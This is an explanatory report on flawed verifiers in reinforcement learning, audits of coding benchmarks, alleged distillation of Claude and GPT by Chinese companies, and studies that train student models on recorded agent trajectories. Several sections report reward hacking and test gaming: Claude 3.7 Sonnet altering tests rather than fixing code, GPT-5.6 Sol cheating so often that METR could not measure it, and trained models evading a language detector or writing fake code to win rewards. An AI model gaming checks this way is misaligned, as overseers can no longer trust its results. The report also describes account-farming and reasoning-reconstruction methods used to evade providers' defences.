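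Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They had models add and subtract long decimals, because a program can always compute the true answer. They planted faults in the verifier and used it to train two small models. When trained with a sound verifier, these models improved from solving about 20% of the problems to 90%.

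Rejecting right answers mostly slowed training. Even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English, both models recovered. One learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to evade the language detector. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the verifier passed answers that were merely close, nearly every attempt earned the reward within about 50 training steps, and progress stopped well below the normal level. When it passed any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of otherwise ordinary solutions and stalled. Models rewarded for "python" began to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

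In one comparison, the team halved the range of near misses that the verifier would accept, leaving only those on one side of the true answer. The changed verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training than the original, but the models trained with it did worse, apparently because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. A verifier's advertised accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in training, and a developer may have to train a model with it to find out.

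Egashira and colleagues also found that using a perfect verifier at every tenth step, and the faulty one otherwise, largely fixed the cases where progress had stalled. The cases where accuracy collapsed needed the perfect verifier at every second step. If this carries over to agents, a developer with a cheap, faulty verifier could repair much of the damage with occasional expensive checks. However, the experiments used small models on one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers designed the faults themselves.

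### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model discovers flaws in the verifier on its own, and training reinforces exploiting them. Patel and AJ describe an example from before language models, in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. More recently, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes changed the tests instead of fixing the program. Anthropic greatly reduced this behaviour in the next generation by improving its environments, clarifying the reward signals and monitoring for hacks. Patel and AJ say this took immense expertise.

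Engineers often learn of a gap only after a model has exploited it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and it has remained so even though models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year. Brown recommends short training runs on one environment at a time to see what a model picks up, since some faults appear only once reinforcement learning begins. He also finds that model judges are good at recognising a hack afterwards if a person reading the record would recognise it too, and that a growing collection of past hacks helps developers correct their rewards.

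### What audits of coding tests found

The best evidence on how often experts get verifiers wrong comes from public benchmarks. These measure finished models, but they mostly use past repairs and hidden tests, as the training tasks do.

Verifiers can have serious flaws even after human review. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates to remove unfair tests and vague instructions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the instructions did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for additional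 functions that the instructions did not ask for. The remaining flawed problems had miscellaneous faults.

One problem asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function by the name the original programmer chose, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three faults.

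The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. The 82 flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full set, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Yet 59.4% may be the more relevant figure for training. A developer who looks for tasks with very low pass rates selects much as OpenAI's auditors did, and will collect unfair tasks along with hard ones.

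The same audit shows how an over-strict test can reward memory instead of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not specify, so a competent solver who had not seen it before would fail. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's published history.

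OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it comes from the data company Scale AI and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

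The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the set must be broken tasks that models pass anyway. Some of these have tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, and the agents in only 4.1%. Models may pass others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an independent audit that estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is roughly compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

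Private training tasks may be better or worse than benchmarks. Benchmarks get months of attention from specialists and then public scrutiny, which few training tasks are likely to get. But a lab can watch what its model learns from a private task and withdraw the task if the learning goes wrong. The automatic checks that builders apply to tasks extracted from GitHub would miss most of the faults that OpenAI found, because the original repair already has the function name that its own tests expect. In their survey, Li and colleagues consider methods for checking an environment's correctness well established, unlike methods for checking its realism or diversity, but the audits suggest that even the established methods miss many faults.

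### A model whose score depends on how cheating counts

Similar problems now affect measurements of the strongest agents. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite contains over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

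METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test setup or uses methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness, so the estimate depends on how the evaluator treats those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
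| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval in the middle row is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concludes from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model is not far ahead of its competitors, so the 270-hour figure probably has more to do with the verifiers than with the model. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

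GPT-5.6 Sol may have acquired the habit because verifiers in its training accepted similar behaviour, but METR's finding does not establish this. METR also points out that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. One of the best-funded developers released a model that looks for gaps in verifiers, and a specialist evaluator could not fully correct for this on a suite of modest size. A developer training on millions of attempts can inspect only a tiny fraction by hand.

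### Whether the difficulty protects the leaders

These findings could support the case for a barrier. If nobody can predict from error rates whether a verifier will work, developers have to find out by training on it, and the leading developers have done the most training. They also have the largest collections of past hacks and the strongest models for finding new ones. Patel and AJ add that a better reasoning model makes a better judge, which helps to train the next model. The 17-point gap between the two judges in Plesner and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much a good judge helps.

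That advantage is narrower than it seems, because a latecomer can rent a strong model as a judge without having trained one. OpenAI says that improving models have made flaws in tests easier to find than they were recently, and rivals can use such models to audit their own tasks. They can also read the published audits and avoid tests that import a function by a name the task doesn't specify. Rivals can thus learn cheaply about faults that a leader discovered through expensive training runs, though the leader presumably keeps many more to itself.

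The leaders' own flawed verifiers are also evidence against the barrier. SWE-bench Verified contains unfair tests even though each problem had three expert reviews, and nearly a third of the tasks are broken in a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies the leading labs. If private tasks were equally faulty, a lab that bought 10,000 would get about 7,000 sound ones and would also spend computing time on the 3,000 broken ones. Yet the leaders' agents are the best in the world. Unless the leaders' private verifiers are far better than their public ones, a latecomer can train a strong agent with verifiers about as flawed as theirs.

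This argument is strongest for code, where the audits are public and a test can at least be run. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the rubrics and application replicas that labs use for office work. The case for a lasting advantage in office work rests mainly on statements from people who sell environments, and it is harder to confirm or dismiss.

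## What a copier can and cannot see in an agent's output

The case for a barrier rests on the premise that an agent's outputs do not reveal the environments and verifiers used to train it. A customer of a commercial coding agent still gets a detailed record of its work, and usually owns the computer it works on.

### A coding session from the customer's side

Software developers usually reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it requests over the internet. Suppose a customer wants Anthropic's Claude to repair the calendar library that rejects 29 February. The customer's program sends the instruction and a list of tools, with the required format for requests to each tool. The model cannot run anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it writes a structured request, the customer's code or Anthropic's servers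 carry it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Each request contains an identifier, the name of a tool and the input for that tool, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The model might begin with a terminal command that searches the project for the word "leap". The customer's program runs the command and returns the output under the same identifier. The model then asks to open a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads an error message and changes the line again. The session ends when the model stops asking for tools and writes an ordinary reply.

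By then the customer holds:

- the instruction and the descriptions of the tools
- every request the model made, in order, including the ones that led nowhere
- every result, because the customer's own machine produced it
- any text the model wrote between requests
- the finished patch

The customer can see all of the agent's actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the terminal and the text editor among the "client tools", which run in the customer's application. The customer therefore supplies the environment and can inspect its whole state $s_t$, while the agent sees only what its commands return.

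Access to the live agent weakens the best argument that a copier needs environments like the leader's, which is that recordings do not show a student how to recover from problems the teacher never met. With live access, the copier can save the container at any step. If the student opens the wrong file at step twelve, the copier can give the teacher that exact situation and record what it does next. The copier can also run the same task many times and apply its own tests to each result. All this costs money, but none of it requires seeing inside the provider's environments.

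### What stays hidden

Anthropic's developer documentation explains that customers get at most a summary of the model's reasoning, which is what it writes to itself before acting. On some models they get no text at all unless they ask for it. The response also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's program must send back unchanged as the session continues. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved on his disk and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

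Hidden reasoning would be a serious obstacle to copying mathematical skill. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their examples and kept only the final solutions, the student model did worse than with no training. Hiding an agent's reasoning removes less information, because many of its false starts and checks are visible in its actions. It opens a file that turns out to be irrelevant, or runs a test that fails and goes back. But the copier can't see why the agent chose that file, or which explanations of the fault it dismissed without testing them.

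The customer also can't see how the developer trained the model. The agent's output doesn't include the practice projects, their tests, or the failed attempts from training, of which there may have been millions. It also leaves out the order of the tasks, their pass rates, and the record of cheats that forced engineers to rewrite the graders.

Some of these secrets would help a copier more than others. A leader's schedule of tasks suits the leader's model, and a weaker model would need a different one. A copier can find substitutes for many of the coding tasks on GitHub. Lacking the verifiers is probably the greatest obstacle, particularly for office work, because developers find many of a verifier's faults only by training a model with it.

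### When the provider runs the tools

Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code-execution tools for Claude, run on the provider's servers and return their results in the response. A copier cannot save and restore an environment it does not control, so it cannot restart the agent from a chosen point. This hardly matters for web search, because the copier can supply its own search engine.

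A provider could go further by keeping the agent's whole working environment on its own servers and returning only the finished patch. The copier would then have only an instruction and an answer, much like the bare solutions that failed to teach mathematics. But customers would have to move their code, test machines and often private data to the provider. Many customers pay for an agent because it works where their files already are, so the provider could lose sales.

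### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude on a large scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies generated over 16 million exchanges using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly through resellers whose networks replace each banned account with a new one.

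| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; politically safe rewrites of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents; use and coordination of tools |

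About 99% of the traffic came from the two companies that mainly wanted agent skills. If the figures are right, those companies thought recordings of an agent were worth collecting in bulk, even without its training environments.

Anthropic does not define an exchange. If it means one request and one reply, and a coding session takes about a hundred of them, then MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to about 130,000 sessions. That would cover 26,000 tasks five times each. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 25,000 tasks from GitHub. If each session uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, as Erdil and colleagues assume, it would cost $7.50, and all the sessions together would cost about $1 million. The actual cost could be higher, because the customer's program sends the growing history back with each request, or lower, because resellers charge less than the official price. Either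 way, it is small compared with the $2 million to $20 million that 10,000 tasks cost at commercial prices.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting outputs, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model. A company copying this way can keep up with the teacher model for as long as it has access.

### Claude as task writer and grader

According to Anthropic, the companies used Claude in three ways. The most familiar was to train on its responses, which copies the agent's behaviour. They also had Claude write tasks, and DeepSeek had it grade answers. The tasks and grades supply parts of a training environment.

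Anthropic says that distillers aim either to gather good responses or to "generate tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning. A copier does not need to guess which tasks trained Claude, because it can ask Claude to write new ones. Expert labour makes up most of the cost of a task bought from a vendor, and a model that can do the work can replace some of that labour. The copier still has to check that each task is solvable and that its grader is fair.

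According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek would send Claude its own model's answers with a list of criteria, and Claude's scores would replace $r_i$ in DeepSeek's formula. This would be most useful for work with no test or answer key, such as a report or a slide deck. DeepSeek would get a leading model's judgement without seeing the verifiers that shaped it, but would also inherit Claude's blind spots.

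The number of exchanges limits how much DeepSeek can have done this way. Even if all 150,000 had been grades, they would have covered about 9,400 questions once, at 16 answers per question. Training the first version of R1 took about 5.3 million attempts, about 35 times the number of exchanges. DeepSeek may have used Claude to grade a small run, or used its grades to train a cheaper judge that could then have scored any number of answers, but Anthropic does not say which.

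According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also got around the concealed reasoning by showing Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. The resulting account is invented and may differ from what the model actually did. That may not matter much, since student models in the mathematics experiments learned from reasoning that contained many errors. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

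A copier can ask the model for tasks and grades and use them to build a new environment. The premise that an agent's outputs do not reveal its training environments therefore holds only for ordinary sessions, in which a customer asks for a repair and gets one.

### OpenAI, the US agencies and Reuters

OpenAI made similar accusations eleven days before Anthropic, in a letter of 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences. According to The News International, OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had reached its models through intermediaries that disguised the source. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

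Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies have moved beyond extracting reasoning to multi-stage pipelines, which generate synthetic data, clean it and then train the model on preferences between responses. The last stage needs something to decide which response is better, though OpenAI does not say what does this. Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

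On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning about the copying of American models, under the title *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Much of the alleged copying concerns agents. For example, the agencies say that StepFun collected data from Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model, and that Moonshot sought material for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and software engineering.

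Some of the models listed in the advisory do not fit its claims well. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, long after the first versions of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may mean later versions, but they do not say so. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it hardly counts as extracting a restricted capability.

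The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's account. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and rely on industry disclosures about networks of fake accounts. Both appear in Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld adds that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns but present no direct evidence.

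In November 2026, Reuters reported on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The Straits Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In another, from February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for agents that cooperate on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

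These documents are good evidence that the practice exists, because researchers describe their own methods in them. But the examples are small, and most use models that were no longer the strongest. They do not confirm the fake accounts or the millions of exchanges.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the ministry also said that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese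 models".

Anthropic and the three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that AI companies commonly distil other systems in ordinary research. American companies have also distilled each other's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that OpenAI's output had helped to train models at his company xAI. The American complaint is about scale, false identities and breach of contract. In the remarks that Chen and Li report, the ministry's spokesperson defended the technique and did not discuss the accounts.

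Many Western readers had little sympathy either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes sceptical commentators who pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had trained its models on pirated books. These are fair points about consistency, but they have no bearing on whether the copying worked.

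### How much the evidence supports

Chinese companies probably collected American models' outputs in large quantities. Three American developers reported it separately, and Reuters found Chinese researchers describing the same methods at a smaller scale. It is less certain how much each company collected. Anthropic says in a post that it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that the collection campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

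The totals may also include ordinary use. Anthropic says resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and the agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. A MiniMax programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's rules on access, but the exchange counts as distillation only if MiniMax trains on it.

Even a precise count of examples or tokens would not measure how much skill the copiers gained. A thousand well-chosen solutions taught the s1 model about as much as 59,000 did. A billion tokens sounds like a lot but is only 2,000 agent sessions of 500,000 tokens each. The teacher's strength is not a reliable guide either, since GPT-5.3-Codex, one of OpenAI's coding agents, was a weak teacher in a later experiment.

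A proper measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the American data, and comparing the two on tasks that neither had practised. The accused companies could do this, but nobody has published such a comparison for their models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Asia Times, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

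### Defences

Providers' main defences are to conceal part of the output, detect customers who are collecting training data, and check who their customers are.

Hiding an agent's reasoning does little harm to honest customers, because most of them want the repaired program and not the reasoning behind it. But a provider cannot hide the commands of a coding agent that works on the customer's computer, because the computer must receive each command to run it. A student model could learn from those commands.

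Detection relies on patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless alone but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. A single account may reveal little, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each. That is perhaps seven coding sessions, which a busy programmer might get through in a week. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they see. Some copiers are also studying how to avoid detection, since the Jamestown Foundation, an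 American think tank, found Chinese research on distilling models undetected.

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic says people most often opened such accounts by exploiting the routes for students, security researchers and startups, and it has tightened the checks there. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse in general against keeping their products easy to access. If a provider demands more proof from new customers, more of them will go elsewhere.

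The agencies also recommend altering responses to suspected copiers without telling them. A provider can shorten the reasoning, vary the route to a correct answer, or pass the requests to a weaker model. SecureWorld points out that honest customers with heavy use might then get worse service without knowing why. This defence is harder to apply to agents. If the altered commands still repair the program, the recording is still a usable example. If they do not, the copier's own tests will expose the failure, and the agencies say that copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A weaker model would still reduce the number of successful sessions, particularly on the hardest tasks, so the copier would pay more for each one.

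## Training a student on recorded agent trajectories

A copier who runs a leading agent in their own containers can record everything it does. Several teams have tested how much a student model learns from such records. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenThoughts-Agent, a mostly academic project that released its data, its models and the results of more than 100 controlled experiments. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes 207,489 trajectories released by the chip company Nvidia. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses only 1,500 trajectories and examines which attempts are worth recording. In all the imitation experiments described here, the student trained without any score from a verifier.

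### From a task to a training example

The copier first needs tasks, each with a container in which an agent can work. Ahmad and colleagues took theirs from the second version of SWE-rebench, which offers more than 32,000 ready-made containers built from GitHub projects. They kept only projects that use one of nine programming languages and have licences that allow redistribution, which left about 20,000 pull requests.

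The copier then connects a teacher model to a harness, which logs every command and result while the model works in the container. The Nvidia team used two teachers and two open-source harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, to capture varied working styles. Attempts averaged 58 to 131 turns, depending on the teacher and harness, where a turn is one message from the model.

The team then discarded attempts in which the agent ran out of turns, left the code unchanged, altered the tests or made malformed tool requests. A program also checked every terminal command and rejected attempts in which the agent looked for the fix in the project's version history, since a student trained on those would learn to do the same.

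Finally, the student trains on what remains. Developers usually adapt the ordinary fine-tuning loss by adding a mask $m_t$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the teacher wrote and 0 for tokens that a tool returned. The student still reads the tool results, because they are part of the preceding text $y_{<t}$, but training does not push it to predict them. In use, the container will produce the error messages and file listings, and the student only has to decide what to do about them.

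### Which trajectories teach the most

Raoof and colleagues changed one part of this process at a time. For each variant they collected 10,000 trajectories and trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which took 160 GPU-hours. They tested the student three times on each of three benchmarks. These were a sample of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hand-written command-line tasks in fields such as security, biology and system administration; and a quicker 100-task stand-in for Terminal-Bench. The usual teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI.

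The source of the tasks made the biggest difference. The team compared 95 sources, and the students scored between 0% and 32.3% on the SWE-bench sample. The best source was SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs in real projects. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%, and the best source was Super User, a forum where people ask for help with their computers. Each of these two sources did much worse on the other benchmark. The standard errors were one to two points, so the order in the middle of the ranking is partly luck, but the gap between the best and worst sources is far too large to be luck.

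Combining sources made the student's scores on the two benchmarks more balanced. The student scored 30.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench when all 10,000 tasks came from the best source, and 29.3% and 8.2% when they were divided among the best four. Spreading the tasks over 32 sources lowered the SWE-bench score to 20.3%.

Choosing harder tasks improved the results, but having a language model rewrite the tasks to make them clearer or harder did not help at this scale. Keeping the tasks for which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave an average of 17.4% over the three benchmarks, compared with 14.1% for tasks picked at random. A closed model can therefore help a copier choose training tasks without acting as the teacher.

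The team also tested three filters on finished trajectories, which removed those that hit a time limit, those from sub-agents, or those with fewer than five turns. The last worked best. Longer trajectories contain more text, which might explain the gain, so the researchers also compared training sets of equal size, about 145 million tokens each. The student trained on longer trajectories scored 24.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 19.3% and 7.1% for one trained on a random selection. This fits the mathematics results, in which training on ordinary worked solutions helped little. An agent that finishes in three turns has probably not shown the student how to search for a fault or respond to an error.

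### Why more attempts at the same tasks stop helping

The simplest way to get more data is to have the teacher repeat tasks it has already done. Raoof and colleagues found that this eventually stops helping. When they went from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories without adding new tasks, the score on the SWE-bench sample rose by three points and the Terminal-Bench score fell by two, both within the margin of error.

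*SWE-Trail* gives some idea of why. Li and colleagues, from the University of Connecticut and the Chinese company Ant Group, had the open-weight model GLM-5.1 make five attempts at each of 300 GitHub issues. One attempt per issue solved 58 on average. The second attempt added 13, the third 8, the fourth 5 and the fifth 3. When all five attempts at an issue failed, they mostly changed the same files. On a scale where 0 means no files in common and 1 means identical sets, the average overlap between two failed attempts was 0.84.

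Raoof and colleagues overcame the plateau by making the tasks more varied. One of their four sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 distinct questions, so they had a language model rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions of the same underlying problems. Training on 100,000 trajectories then gave 55.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench, which was 7.7 and 5.0 points better than training on 31,600. The same kind of rewriting had not helped at 10,000 trajectories, presumably because the tasks were not yet repeating much. Using eight sources instead of four did not reliably improve results, and using sixteen made them worse on every benchmark.

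Li and colleagues tried to make the repeated attempts more varied. A language model first analyses the earlier attempts at an issue and writes rules for recognising situations that deserve more effort. In one issue, for example, every failed attempt had edited the code and then kept reading files without running the tests. When a new attempt reaches such a situation, the system has the teacher propose eight possible next actions. It briefly runs the default and one alternative from the same saved state, then continues with whichever has made clearer progress. The system does not show the teacher the earlier attempts, so the teacher's reasoning does not depend on information the student will lack.

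They trained a 124-billion-parameter model on 1,500 trajectories collected in this way, plus other training data that stayed the same throughout. It solved 65.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repairs in nine programming languages, and 42.8% of SWE-bench Pro. The same model trained on independent attempts solved 63.3% and 41.2%. The improvement was small but appeared in all three training runs, and a second, smaller student gained 3.1 and 2.4 points. There is weaker evidence that the earlier attempts caused the gain, because the advantage over a version of the system that had no earlier attempts to analyse was 2.2 and 0.9 points, and both confidence intervals include zero.

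A copier with live access to a closed model could use the same technique, but the technique improves the student by only a couple of points, far less than choosing good tasks does.

### Failed attempts are useful too

*SWE-Trail* also casts doubt on whether a copier should collect as many successes as possible. The version without earlier attempts produced 329 successful trajectories out of 1,500, compared with 292 for independent sampling, but its student scored only 0.1 points higher on the multilingual benchmark. All the students trained on failures as well as successes.

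Ahmad and colleagues compared training on all of their 207,489 trajectories with training on only the 65,244 that repaired the fault. These successes make up 31% of the collection (the paper gives 40.6%, which does not match its counts). Students trained on the whole collection did better, by two to three points on SWE-bench Verified and by more than seven on the multilingual benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues think that failed attempts show the student how to work through complicated situations. However, the whole collection is about three times the size of the successful part, and they did not control for this. The safer conclusion is that including failed attempts is better for the student than leaving them out.

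A test suite is therefore useful to a copier as a filter, but not essential. The copier still needs working containers where the teacher can run its commands. In the Nvidia study, these came from public collections.

### How close the students come to their teachers

Raoof and colleagues made the final OpenThoughts-Agent model by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7. They tested it on seven benchmarks, five of which they had not used while developing the method. The last column of the table gives the share of the score gap between student and teacher that training closed, $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $b$ and $s$ are the student's scores before and after training and $t$ is the teacher's score.

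| Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% | 63.9% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% | 32.7% | 74% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in six languages) | 28.9% | 32.4% | 46.5% | 20% |
| BFCL (calling tools correctly) | 68.3% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 98% |
| MedAgentBench (working with clinical records) | 6.8% | 47.8% | 55.4% | 84% |
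| GAIA (multi-step research questions) | 9.7% | 23.6% | 45.4% | 39% |
| FinanceAgent (analysing company filings) | 9.3% | 44.0% | 60.0% | 68% |
| Average | 22.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% | 67% |

These comparisons are approximate because the researchers gave each model the harness that suited it best and tested a less heavily compressed version of the teacher than the one that produced the trajectories. Some of the SWE-bench tests are also unfair, though this affects all three scores.

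The student closed about 65% of the gap on the five held-out benchmarks and about 73% on the other two, so it had learned more than the tests the researchers were targeting. It improved greatly on clinical records, although its training tasks came from four sources covering software faults, computer help and cryptocurrency questions. Much of what it learned was probably general terminal skills, such as finding the right file, issuing a valid command and reading the result. It improved least on Aider Polyglot, which depends more on how well a model already writes code.

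Narrower skills need less data. SWE-Lego, another group's model that also started from Qwen3-32B, trained on 18,000 trajectories and scored 51.0% on SWE-bench Verified, three points below the model trained on 100,000. But it scored only 16.1% on Terminal-Bench and 15.3% on FinanceAgent, and it averaged 34.7% over the seven benchmarks. OpenSWE-32B, a more extreme case, scored close to zero on several of the other benchmarks. Its developers reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but Raoof and colleagues measured 44.0% on their sample of 100 problems and could not fully explain the difference. A score on one coding benchmark therefore shows little about how much of an agent's general skill a copier has acquired.

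The Nvidia students began from Qwen3 models of similar size. The best started from Qwen3-Coder, which is specialised in programming. Training raised its score from 51.6% to 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, from 33.5% to 57.1% on the multilingual benchmark and from 28.4% to 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro. It did best in a mode without separate reasoning, which it had learned from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. That teacher scores 72.0%, 68.3% and 53.6% on these benchmarks, so training closed about half, two thirds and one third of the gap. Imitation achieved the least on SWE-bench Pro, which has the longest tasks, with repairs that usually involve several files.

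Training on recorded trajectories closed most of the gap in repairing software between a general-purpose model and one specialized for programming. Before training, the general-purpose Qwen3 model solved 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified, about 30 points less than the programming version of the same size. After both had trained on the same trajectories without reasoning, the general-purpose model was one point behind in OpenHands and seven points behind in SWE-agent.

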